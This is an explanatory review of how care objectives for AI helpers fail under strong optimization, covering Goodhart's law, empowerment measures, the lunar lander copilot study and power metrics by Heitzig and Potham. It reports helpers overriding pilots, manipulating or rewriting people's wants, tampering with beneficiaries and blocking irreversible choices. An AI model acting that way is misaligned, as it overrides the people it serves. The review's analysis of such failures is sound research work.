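# How objectives for caring AI fail under strong optimization: empowerment, goal inference and prosocial rewards

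## Care objectives as proxies, and how proxies fail

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained a software copilot to help people land a simulated spacecraft, and gave it a bonus for keeping the craft easy to control. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, and the craft did not land.

The bonus was a care proxy, a measurable quantity that a designer uses in place of a person's real good. The helper is the AI system that pursues an objective containing such a proxy, and the beneficiary is the person its designers want it to benefit. A bystander is anyone else whom the helper affects but whose interests its objective omits. Nobody has managed to write a person's good as a formula, so the helper has to pursue something that a program can compute. At first, the proxy and the person's good usually rise together. With a small bonus, for example,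 the human pilots landed more often than with none. The proxy starts to fail when the objective gives it a large weight, or when the helper becomes very good at raising it.

### Why an objective that cares, and which ones

A helper that only follows orders has no basis for acting when its orders don't cover a situation and the person's goal is unclear. An objective that refers to the person's good would cover those cases too. Du and colleagues defend their bonus in roughly this way, arguing that a robot can clear the heavy objects out of a hallway without knowing where the person in it wants to go.

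Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) argue in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* that care drives intelligence. They define stress as the gap between current and optimal conditions, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and pursue such relief. On this account, an agent becomes more intelligent as the range of things it can care about widens, and the Bodhisattva's vow to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life becomes a design principle. They say the sensors an agent uses to measure its own states have to be turned outward to measure the states of others. This requires a proxy, because a sensor pointed at another person records a heart rate, a click or a position, and somebody has to decide which reading stands for that person's stress.

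Researchers have tried several proxies for care. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can determine later states of the world, so a helper that raises it keeps the person's options open. A helper can also infer the person's goal from behaviour and work toward it. The standard formal setting for this is an assistance game, in which the human and helper share one reward function that only the human knows. A simpler approach rewards the helper whenever the person succeeds at a task. For groups, designers have rewarded equality, usually by penalizing differences between one agent's payoff and the payoffs of others. Some have also rewarded the helper for influence, meaning how much its actions change what other agents do.

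### Reward, policy, horizon and pressure

Many of these helpers learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the program receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program's policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action, to increase the total reward. The planning horizon is how many steps ahead count toward that total. Instead of a hard cut-off, many designers use a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. At a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now, and at 0.99 for about nine tenths. A helper trained with a one-minute horizon won't learn to teach people skills, because the benefits of teaching take longer than that to appear.

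Optimization pressure is how hard the search pushes toward high scores. Picking the best of a billion plans applies far more of it than picking the better of two. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, represent it with a parameter, λ. Their agent maximizes λ times the proxy reward, minus a penalty for straying from a default way of behaving. Near λ = 0 it sticks to the default, and at large λ the proxy reward dominates. In their model, disaster requires a competent agent. A robot with random weights in its network just falls over, while a superintelligent one that pursues an arbitrary target may rearrange the world to reach it.

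### Bits, and people who make mistakes

Mutual information counts, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For actions A and later states S,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains for someone who knows A. Suppose a person picks evenly among eight doors and always ends up in the room behind the chosen one. An onlooker who missed the choice needs three yes-or-no questions to find out the room, and one who saw it needs none, so the mutual information is 3 bits. Noise lowers the figure. A switch that someone sets evenly to on or off carries 1 bit about a lamp that always obeys, about 0.53 bits if the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, and nothing if it does the opposite half the time. The formula makes no reference to whether the person likes the rooms. Eight prison cells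 give 3 bits just as eight holiday houses do.

Helpers that infer goals need a model of how people act that allows for mistakes. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to that person, including its future consequences, and β measures how reliably they choose well. As *Human irrationality* (2021) explains, β = 0 gives uniformly random choice, and the person approaches perfect choice as β grows. If a person has two routes home, one worth 2 and the other worth 1, they take the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

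A decent argument for the model comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which proves that if we assume only that a person gets a satisfactory reward on average, the Boltzmann distribution has maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no other assumption about how they choose. The model remains the standard in systems that learn from human preferences, and most of them treat β as fixed, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). The main objection, made in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is that people fail to act optimally in ways that noise does not cover. For example, under this model, someone who takes the long road every day out of habit looks like someone who likes the long road.

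### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The copilot's problem is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A Goodhart failure occurs when increasing a proxy stops helping, or harms, whatever the proxy stood for. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause such failures and often occur together.

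Regressional failure comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a helper tries a hundred daily routines with an old man and keeps the one after which he reports feeling best. His report reflects his real wellbeing plus whatever else moved his answer that day, so the winning routine is partly good and partly lucky. If luck and quality vary equally and both follow the bell curve, a routine that scores two points above average is, on average, about one point better. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this problem. The harm is limited, because the top-scoring routine is still the best choice on the evidence. One complaint in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* is that Goodhart's original law does not seem to have been about this effect.

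Noise becomes dangerous when very large errors are common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, the goal plus an error independent of it, and ask how M and G correlate among only the top-scoring options. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation falls toward zero extremely slowly, and selecting for higher scores keeps improving results. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors occasionally occur, the correlation turns negative, and among the highest scorers a higher score goes with a worse result. Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that when the measure and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, a chooser should not select more narrowly than the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. They also construct a case in which the expected harm is unlimited because the errors are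 wildest where the goal is lowest. Something similar could happen in care, since the people who are worst off may well be the ones whose signals a helper reads least accurately.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent and find that this changes nothing essential when both have light tails. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the harmful regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the goal and so nobody can inspect the tail of the error measured against it. They are probably right that no one can locate the breaking point in advance, but the theorems do not establish that the tails are thick, so that remains a guess.

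Extremal failure happens when pursuing a high score leads to situations where the proxy was never a good measure of the goal. For example, a helper learns from readings taken over a winter that a resident is more comfortable the warmer the room, which is true between 15 and 22 degrees, and sets the heating to 35. Here the learned relationship was too simple. In other cases, the relationship is correct within the observed range, but a different one holds outside it. The hovering copilot also looks like an extremal failure. A steadier craft is easier to land in ordinary flight, but the craft may be steadiest when it stays in the air.

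Causal failure happens when an intervention breaks the link between a proxy and the goal it tracks. People recovering from a hip operation walk more as they heal, so step counts track recovery, but a helper that wants a higher count can attach the pedometer to a dog. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. The helper could also press the patient to walk through the pain. The steps would be real, but the count would no longer track the state of the hip. Neither failure requires the helper to be ignorant, because the action itself breaks the link. A helper can also raise a proxy by changing the beneficiary instead of serving them, for example by giving a sedative that stops complaints. This is beneficiary tampering.

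In adversarial failure, somebody else is optimizing as well. If a helper assigns care workers by their clients' ratings, workers who find out will coax their clients into giving five stars. Manheim and Garrabrant give the (possibly legendary) example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The beneficiary can also be the other optimizer, since a lonely person whose helper comes only at signs of distress has a reason to show distress. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* includes the objection that this category is too broad to be of much use. The objection has some merit, because the coaxed ratings are a causal failure brought about by the workers instead of the helper.

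### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that a large class of proxies must fail under certain conditions. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so no one can raise every attribute at once. The helper receives an objective that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and it increases that objective step by step as far as it can.

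As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the helper can lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, and score higher. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The theorem also shows that, for any chosen level of utility, the person's utility eventually falls below it if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact set). Diminishing returns in every attribute tend to produce this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

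Their own example concerns a content recommender, with four attributes whose sum is the utility and whose squares may total at most 100. The same arithmetic serves for an invented helper in an old woman's home whose objective lists only comfort and safety:

| | Comfort | Safety | Company | Independence | Proxy | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
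| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

During the first half of the process, the helper benefits the person it serves, and anyone who checked on it then would be pleased. After that, the proxy keeps rising while her utility falls below its starting level.

The loss stops at 14.1 because, under a limit on squares, pushing one attribute below zero frees no more room for the other. Under other limits, the loss can keep growing. Suppose comfort x and independence y must satisfy eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, her utility is x + y, and the helper maximizes only x. If both start at zero, cutting independence to −3 raises comfort to 0.67, and cutting it to −10 raises comfort only to 0.69. Her utility falls from 0 to −2.3 and then to −9.3, yet the helper prefers each step to the one before.

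The philosopher Neth (2026) objects to this model that a proxy can include every attribute and still be too simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines that case. It shows that in a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, disagreement between agent and human about a single state is enough to allow a proxy that drives human value to its minimum as optimization pressure grows. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches. People value the settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If all four settings start out equally likely and the agent reweights each in proportion to exp(kg), where g is the agent's value for the setting and k is the optimization pressure, the chance of a crash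 is 25% at k = 0, 43% at k = 3 and 70% at k = 10.

This result shows that a ruinous proxy could pass a strict check, but not how often training would produce one. Marklund and colleagues try to address the typical case by deriving a minimum number of bits about a person's true preferences that a proxy must carry if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one acceptable outcome, times the number of acceptable outcomes the agent must have on its list before it finds one it can reach. For a complex environment, the product is extremely large. But their proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, except within fixed clusters of equally valuable outcomes, and human preferences are surely more regular than that.

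### Is it the same failure?

Goodhart failures look alike from the outside because the score rises while the person ends up no better off, or worse off. This leaves open whether two care proxies fail for the same reason. One possible common cause is the helper's control over the person. A helper that can change what the person does, wants or can reach has an easy way to raise almost any score about them. When changing something is a means to a higher score, the helper has a control incentive over it. If every failure came from the helper's control, limiting that control might fix them all.

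Removing a supposed cause while leaving everything else unchanged can show whether a failure depends on it, which resemblance cannot. If the failure remains, something else was enough to produce it. If the failure disappears, the supposed cause was necessary in that setting, provided that its removal changed nothing else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in effect ran this test on their own theorem, although they present it as a repair. They forbid the helper to change the attributes that its objective omits. The old woman's company and independence then stay at 7, so any gain the helper still finds in comfort or safety makes her better off, and the failure disappears. The same restriction does not prevent the train crash at the railway junction, because the agent's values already depend on both switches and there is no omitted attribute to freeze.

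The copilot's failure has at least three possible causes: the size of the bonus, the copilot's power to override the pilot, and the way Du and colleagues computed the bonus. They measured how widely the craft's final positions spread over ten random trial runs, rather than calculating empowerment itself. An experimenter could remove each possible cause separately.

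## Helpers that maximize empowerment and the problem of commitment

Du and colleagues used ten random runs to approximate empowerment, a general measure of how much control an animal, person or robot has over its surroundings. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed and named the measure in 2005, and suggested that pursuing empowerment helps living things survive. More sugar gives a bacterium more time and more places to go, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options.

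The formula comes from communication engineering. The capacity of a telephone line is the largest number of bits it can carry when the sender uses the best possible mix of signals. Empowerment treats actions as the signals and the world as the line:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s), taken over all probability distributions p(A | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is a sequence of T actions, and S_T is the state of the world after them. Because the formula takes a maximum, the result depends on what a person could do, not on what they actually do. If the result of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in T steps. The original version used the agent's own later sensor readings in place of S_T. Later versions often use the state of the world, because someone in front of a mirror has a great deal of control over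 what they see but may control nothing else.

In small simulated worlds, programs rewarded only for their own empowerment move to the middle of rooms, use keys and escape predators. Christoph Salge and Polani applied the measure to robots that interact with people in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself. An earlier design for companions in computer games had combined the player's empowerment, the companion's own empowerment and the companion's influence over the player. Salge and Polani reversed the last term, so that the robot's score rises with the human's influence over the robot. Such a robot has reason to keep itself working, keep the person able to act and respond to what the person does, without needing a list of rules or any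 idea of what the person wants.

### A door that locks

Suppose a woman stands at a junction from which she can reach eight rooms. She has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. Seven of the rooms have ordinary doors, and from any of them she can still reach all eight, so she has 3 bits there too. The eighth room's door locks behind her for good. Once she is inside, everything she does leads to the same state, so she has 0 bits.

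Suppose she has a helper that maximizes the sum of her bits over all steps, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the helper blocks the eighth door, she keeps log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits at each step, for a total of 28.1. If it leaves the door open and she walks straight in, the total is 3. If she instead enters with probability q at each step, the expected total is 3/(1 − 0.9(1 − q)), which exceeds 28.1 only if q is below about 1 in 130. So the helper leaves the door open only if she is very unlikely to use it. Her reasons for entering don't affect the total, even if she would like to spend the rest of her life in the room.

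Planning further ahead makes this worse. At a discount factor of 0.99, the helper blocks the door if her chance of entering is at least about 1 in 1,440.

Having the door, using it and shutting herself in are quite different things to the woman, but the helper only sees one number go up or down. Having the eighth door adds 0.19 bits, while using it removes all 3. Yet people mostly want options so that they can use some of them, and using one usually means losing others, at least for a while, just as money spent on a boat can't also be spent on a piano.

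Binding oneself goes further, because the purpose is to lose the option. A gambler who signs a casino's exclusion list wants to be kept out. A helper with a long horizon might even approve, since the gambler will have more money next year and can do more with it. But a monk who takes lifelong vows means to give up marriage, property and travel for good, with no later gain in options to make up for the loss, so a helper that maximizes his options would have reason to stop him from taking the vows.

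### Counting what people actually do

A newer version of the measure moves it from having options toward using them. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define effective empowerment as

E(π_H, π_R) = 𝔼[ Σ γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t) ]

where π_H and π_R are the policies that the human and the robot really follow, a_t is the human's action at step t, γ is the discount factor, and s⁺ is a state drawn from some random later step, with distant steps less likely than near ones. The formula has no maximum over possible behaviour. It asks how much a person's actual choice now reveals about where things will actually end up.

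In practice, this has the advantage that a helper can estimate the quantity from recorded behaviour. Myers and colleagues trained neural networks to match each situation and human action with the states that came later, and rewarded the helper when knowing the human's action made those states easier to predict. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where a program that imitates human players took the human's place. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for a helper acting at random and 5.1 for one using the spread of random runs, as Du and colleagues had done. The new helper also came first in the other two kitchens, and the helper using the older measure did worse than random in both.

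Effective empowerment, however, depends on how predictable a person is. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about the action, so a person who always does the same thing scores zero. If the woman at the junction goes to the kitchen 93% of the time and to each other room 1% of the time, she has about 0.56 bits, although she could reach every room just as easily as before. A helper could raise her score by making her habits less settled, which would be beneficiary tampering. In the locked room, she scores zero under both the old definition and the new one, because nothing she does there affects the future.

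### The lunar lander study

Du and colleagues added empowerment to an ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human, with c ≥ 0

The weight c sets how much the person's empowerment counts. In the game Lunar Lander, a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, which appear in a random place. The copilot has the same controls as the player. It receives the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. R_original rewards it for landing between the flags.

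Du and colleagues first trained copilots with simulated pilots, which they made by damaging a program that could land by itself 58% of the time. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best. The table gives the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot of each kind.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
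| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways only | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that made random errors, probably because a wrong input does less harm when the craft is stable. It made no real difference for the pilot that kept repeating its actions.

Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played the game. Each had 25 practice rounds, followed by 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the bonus and 50 with one trained without it. Nobody told them how the copilots differed, and the order varied from person to person. The copilots had already trained on 500 rounds with the repeating pilot, and they kept learning from each participant. People landed 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001).

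The survey results are less clear. On a seven-point scale, participants agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55), and this difference remained significant after correcting for the number of questions. They also rated their own control higher (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after the correction. Their comments suggest that the copilot generally kept the craft steadier but took away some of their left and right steering. The study therefore shows that the bonus helped people land, but provides much weaker evidence that it gave them more control, as it was meant to.

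Du and colleagues give no landing rates for the higher weights at which the copilot hovered, so their study doesn't show how gradually help turned into obstruction. The copilot seems to have hovered because landing ends the game, and after that the pilot can't affect anything. If so, calculating empowerment exactly would not have helped, because the pilot's true empowerment also drops to zero on landing.

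The overriding probably has a separate cause. The ten random runs measured how far the craft could move from where it was, regardless of who was steering, so ignoring the pilot did not lower the copilot's score. Effective empowerment would penalize ignoring the pilot, since a pilot whose inputs have no effect has zero bits. But it would not penalize staying in the air, so a copilot scored that way might let the pilot fly anywhere they liked but still keep them from landing.

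The small weight worked because the copilot also had a reward for landing. The designers knew what the player was trying to do and wrote it into R_original, so the bonus only had to be small enough not to outweigh that term. In the junction example, no one has written a reward term for what the woman is trying to do.

### Cannell's argument and his critics

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) makes the most ambitious case for empowerment, proposing it as the goal for AI far more capable than people. The essay starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any final goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence. If that is right, a helper can give people the means to pursue their own goals without having to learn what they value.

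Cannell uses the same idea to argue that Goodhart's law largely doesn't apply to empowerment. Suppose P(w_t) is a person's power in the world at time t, and V(w_t) is how much they value that world. Cannell argues that, for a wide class of value functions V, the plan that maximizes Σ γᵗ P(w_t) approaches the plan that maximizes Σ γᵗ V(w_t) as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If so, empowerment becomes a better proxy for the person's values as the planner looks further ahead.

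Cannell sketches this result without proving it, but experiments give it some support. Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques (2021) built a simulated assistant that tried to keep many states within another agent's reach, without knowing that agent's reward. It learned to open doors. With a short planning horizon, it also blocked the other agent's way into a tunnel, because the agent would have had fewer places to go inside. With a longer horizon, it stepped aside, and the agent collected a large reward at the end. Myers and colleagues found something similar in a grid of movable obstacles, where a helper that took the most empowering action at each step did far worse than one that planned ahead.

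In the discussion under the essay, Stephen Zhao objects that people don't always want as much empowerment as they can get. A tourist in a submarine deep in the ocean and a protester who lets others tie her to a tree have both chosen to have very few options. Zhao thinks people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences even when this reduces their empowerment, and the hovering copilot is an example of a helper that prevents this.

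Charlie Steiner similarly argues that a helper that maximizes a person's power has a reason to oppose whatever the person wants the power for, because they might spend it. The helper would meet its objective even better by persuading or rewriting the person to want power for its own sake. Steiner compares this to rivers running into the sea, because people who started out with quite different values would all end up wanting power.

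The hardest case comes from a commenter called JenniferRM. Suppose someone has lived for 500 years, climbed mountains, proved theorems and skied on the moons of Saturn, then decides they have had enough and want to die. What would the helper do?

Cannell replies that the lander game is too short. Hovering maximizes empowerment only over the next few moments. If the craft has limited fuel, a crash is fatal, and the pilot can live for years after landing, the most empowering plan is to land safely. This is correct, and the same reasoning applies to much of ordinary life. A medical student gives up most of her free time for years and can do much more afterward. Cannell extends the point to spending, much of which converts one kind of power into another. The submarine trip costs money but yields knowledge and a good story to tell friends. An expensive meal eaten alone at home is one of the few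 purchases that bring no power in return.

But this reply works only where lost options come back. In the house with the locking door they never do, and a longer horizon makes the helper block the door more readily. The reply also fails for the monk, because Cannell's convergence claim covers only "reasonable" value functions, so it excludes a person who values losing an option for its own sake. Cannell concedes that the claim doesn't cover people who wish to die, and accepts that an AI trying to empower a few particular people might seek to end reproduction.

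On saving, Cannell agrees that the measure favours the long term, and so proposes empowerment as a stand-in only for people's long-term wants. The helper should learn short-term wants from people themselves, which is why the title says "almost". Cannell also suggests tuning the helper's discount factor to match the human one, but warns that too much tuning breaks the convergence. Zhao doubts that anyone can choose the cutoff, because a helper with too short a cutoff is myopic and hovers, while one with too long a cutoff never lets the person spend the money. Any division by time also has trouble with commitments, because many of them are long-term wishes. A model of the monk's short-term wants would miss his reasons completely, since he isn't giving in to an impulse.

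Cannell first predicts that the helper would never want someone who wishes to die to give up, but adds that it might already have made them so powerful that they don't need its agreement. JenniferRM answers that the design has failed if people have to overpower or bargain with their helper to get something they may validly want. The same would apply if they wanted any smaller reduction in their power. Cannell then argues instead that preventing suicide counts in favour of the proposal. In Cannell's example, a man called Bob is content until a cosmic ray gives him a tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to stop him from killing himself, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure.

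That argument is persuasive about Bob, but it applies much less to JenniferRM's case, where there is no tumour and the person has had 500 years to think. Another commenter points out that several countries allow euthanasia. Readers can disagree about whether a good helper should ever stand aside here, but the objection doesn't depend on the answer, because a helper that maximizes empowerment would refuse whatever the merits of the case, for the same reason that it blocks the door.

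Two further objections concern what counts as power. One commenter imagines a helper that gives a person a machine that encrypts everything they do and uses the output to decide the fate of the universe. Each action leads to a different outcome, so the person has enormous empowerment, but they can't get an outcome they like because they can't tell which action leads to it. The formula assumes that people can predict the results of their actions. Heitzig and Potham have proposed a different measure of power partly because real people often can't. The same commenter also notes that a sensible person might want to be unable to destroy the sun with a typing error.

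A different commenter asks how the formula distinguishes between making someone richer by giving them resources and doing so by brainwashing them into being hungry for power. Cannell answers that a superhuman AI would find it more efficient to produce the wealth itself. That may be true, but it depends on which method happens to be more efficient. Cannell also allows that the helper may have an incentive to change a person's discount rate to match its own. Making people more patient so that they stop spending would also be beneficiary tampering.

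### A lower bound on reward, and where it stops

Myers and colleagues prove a link between empowerment and getting what one wants, under stated conditions. Let J be the reward that a person achieves on average over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a Boltzmann-rational person with reliability β and a discount factor close enough to 1, the theorem is

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where E is effective empowerment and e is about 2.718. Turned round, J is at least (e/β)√E, so raising a person's effective empowerment raises a floor under their average reward.

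The theorem assumes that every state of the world is equally likely to be the one the person wants. It also assumes that every state stays reachable, a property mathematicians call ergodicity.

Both matter to the proof. First, if people can always get from any state to any other, where they are in the distant future depends on their goal, which shapes everything they do from now on, and not on what they do today. So today's action can carry information about the distant future only by revealing the person's goal. Second, a Boltzmann-rational person reveals a goal only to the extent that some actions serve it better than others. Someone who gains nothing by choosing well picks at random, which reveals nothing about the goal. Third, if actions reveal a lot about the goal, then choosing well must make a large difference to the reward, and the person must be getting a good part of it.

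Commitment violates the reachability assumption in the form the proof requires. The proof requires the distant future to be independent of today's action, but when a door locks, the distant future depends on that action. The condition as Myers and colleagues state it is weaker. It requires only that a person be able to reach every state from the starting point, and the house with the locking door satisfies that.

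A variation on the house shows how badly the inequality can then fail. In this version, all eight doors lock and β = 1, so the woman chooses only slightly better than at random. Since her possible goals are spread evenly, she is equally likely to take any door. Her choice settles where she will be from then on, but it does her hardly any good because it is nearly random. Her effective empowerment is ln 8 = 2.08 in the theorem's natural-logarithm units. The inequality would therefore require an average reward of at least e × √2.08, or about 3.9, but the reward cannot exceed 1.

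Even where every state stays reachable, the theorem guarantees only a minimum for the reward J. A helper can raise that minimum while J itself falls. For example, the theorem still holds if the minimum rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while J drops from 0.9 to 0.5. The guarantee also applies only to an average over goals, so a helper can fail people with one particular goal if it serves enough others.

Worlds that restart from a random state automatically meet the reachability condition, so the condition suits games that people play repeatedly better than it suits a home. Myers and colleagues describe the conflict between empowerment and a person's own goals as perhaps the main risk of their method, and give the example of a family deciding to have a child. The parents will have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, and they can't return to their earlier state. A helper that maximized their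 empowerment could therefore have reason to interfere with the decision.

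## Measures of power for fallible people and for several people

Empowerment is a channel capacity, so it counts every difference a person's actions can make, including differences nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. The helper can connect her controls either to the goals or to a board of seven switches that don't affect the goals. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, she can reach one of the four at one of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A helper that maximizes empowerment therefore connects the board, which leaves her unable to reach any of the goals.

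Mutual information also can't distinguish controls that work from controls that are wired wrongly. Suppose a person has two possible goals and achieves either one 90% of the time when pursuing it. An onlooker learns 0.9 bits from the outcome about which goal the person had. If the wires are crossed, so that each goal's button delivers the other goal, the onlooker still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds.

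### Counting the goals a person can attain

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead measures a person's power by counting the goals they can attain. The AI helper works from a list of goals the person might have, without guessing which one they do have. Each goal is defined by the states of the world that satisfy it. The helper also uses a model of how the person would behave with each goal, which can include mistakes, habits and expectations about other people.

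For a person h with goal g in state s, the goal-attainment capability is

C(s, g) = 1 if s satisfies g, and otherwise γ_h · 𝔼[C(s′, g)]

where s′ is the next state. If the world reaches its last state without satisfying the goal, C is 0. So C is the probability that the person reaches the goal, with a discount for delay. The discount factor γ_h is there because a goal can lose its point if it takes too long to reach.

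Individual power adds these capabilities up over the whole list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ > 1

Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ sets how strongly the measure favours reliability. At ζ = 1, four goals with a 50% chance each count as much as two certain ones. At ζ = 2, the two certain goals are worth 1 bit and the four uncertain ones 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. If k outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, the person has −log₂ k bits, as far below zero as complete control over them is above it. The symmetry is appealing, but it does little to rule out other values, such as 1.5 or 3.

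Aggregate power combines the people:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h(s)), with ξ > 0

People with little power dominate this sum, and the parameter ξ sets how strongly. Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power, a single yes-or-no choice, and the helper considers taking that choice away from one woman. At ξ = 1, no gain to one other person can outweigh her loss, but gains to two others can if each ends up with more than 2 bits. In general, gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 other people cannot outweigh the loss of her only choice, so protecting it against gains to 8 billion people would require a ξ of about 33. At that value, the helper would attend almost entirely to the least powerful people alive. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

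The helper's actual objective is long-term power:

L(s_t) = −log₂ 𝔼[(Σ_u γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−ηP(s_u)))^ρ]

The sum runs over all steps u from the present step t onward, and γ_r is the helper's own discount factor. A larger η makes the helper prefer steady power to power that fluctuates, and a larger ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty. At ρ = 1, a program can calculate L one step at a time.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms like those economists use for welfare. One axiom requires P to rise when power passes from a stronger person to a weaker one who stays the weaker of the two. The axioms determine the shape of the formulas, but the designer chooses the values of most parameters.

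The last parameter, β_r, limits how strongly the helper optimizes L. The helper chooses actions with higher L more often, instead of always choosing the action with the highest L. Heitzig and Potham expect the formula to miss some aspects of power, which a helper that maximized L might ruin.

### Menus and confirmations

Suppose the helper decides how many options, k, to offer someone, and each option satisfies a different goal. A Boltzmann-rational person with reliability β picks the option they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), so their power is

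I = log₂ k + ζ log₂[e^β/(e^β + k − 1)]

The first term grows with the menu and the second shrinks. Their sum is greatest at k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which for β = 2 and ζ = 2 is 6.4. With whole numbers, the best menu has six options:

| Options | Chance of picking the wanted one | Individual power (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
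| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.64 |

Channel capacity is always higher for a longer menu. Allowing for mistakes doesn't by itself change that, because at ζ = 1 individual power also keeps rising with k, although it never exceeds 2.9 bits. The limit on menu length comes from mistakes combined with the preference for reliability.

The best number of options to offer depends heavily on β. A helper offers about 19 options to someone with β = 3 and only two to someone with β = 1. So a helper that underrates a person's judgement will withhold options the person could have used well.

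Mistakes also give the helper a reason to check its orders. Suppose a woman wants the helper to do either A or B, and one time in ten she says the wrong thing. If the helper obeys at once, she gets what she wants 90% of the time, and with γ_h = 0.99 her capability is 0.89. If it waits for her to give the order twice, and starts again when her two answers conflict, her capability rises to 0.96. The helper then does the wrong thing only when she slips twice in a row, which happens 1% of the time. A third request would lower her capability slightly, because the extra delays and accidental cancellations would do more harm than the few remaining errors. So the helper asks for one confirmation and then obeys. A helper that maximizes channel capacity would not ask, because its formula does not account for mistakes.

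In this example, Heitzig and Potham set γ_r to 0, so the helper's objective counts only the woman's power at the moment of choice. The helper has also committed in advance to carrying out a confirmed order. A helper that looks further ahead has a reason to delay anything irreversible, because she keeps the power to decide while it waits. Heitzig and Potham argue that she has no real choice if the helper never carries out the order, so they expect it to obey eventually.

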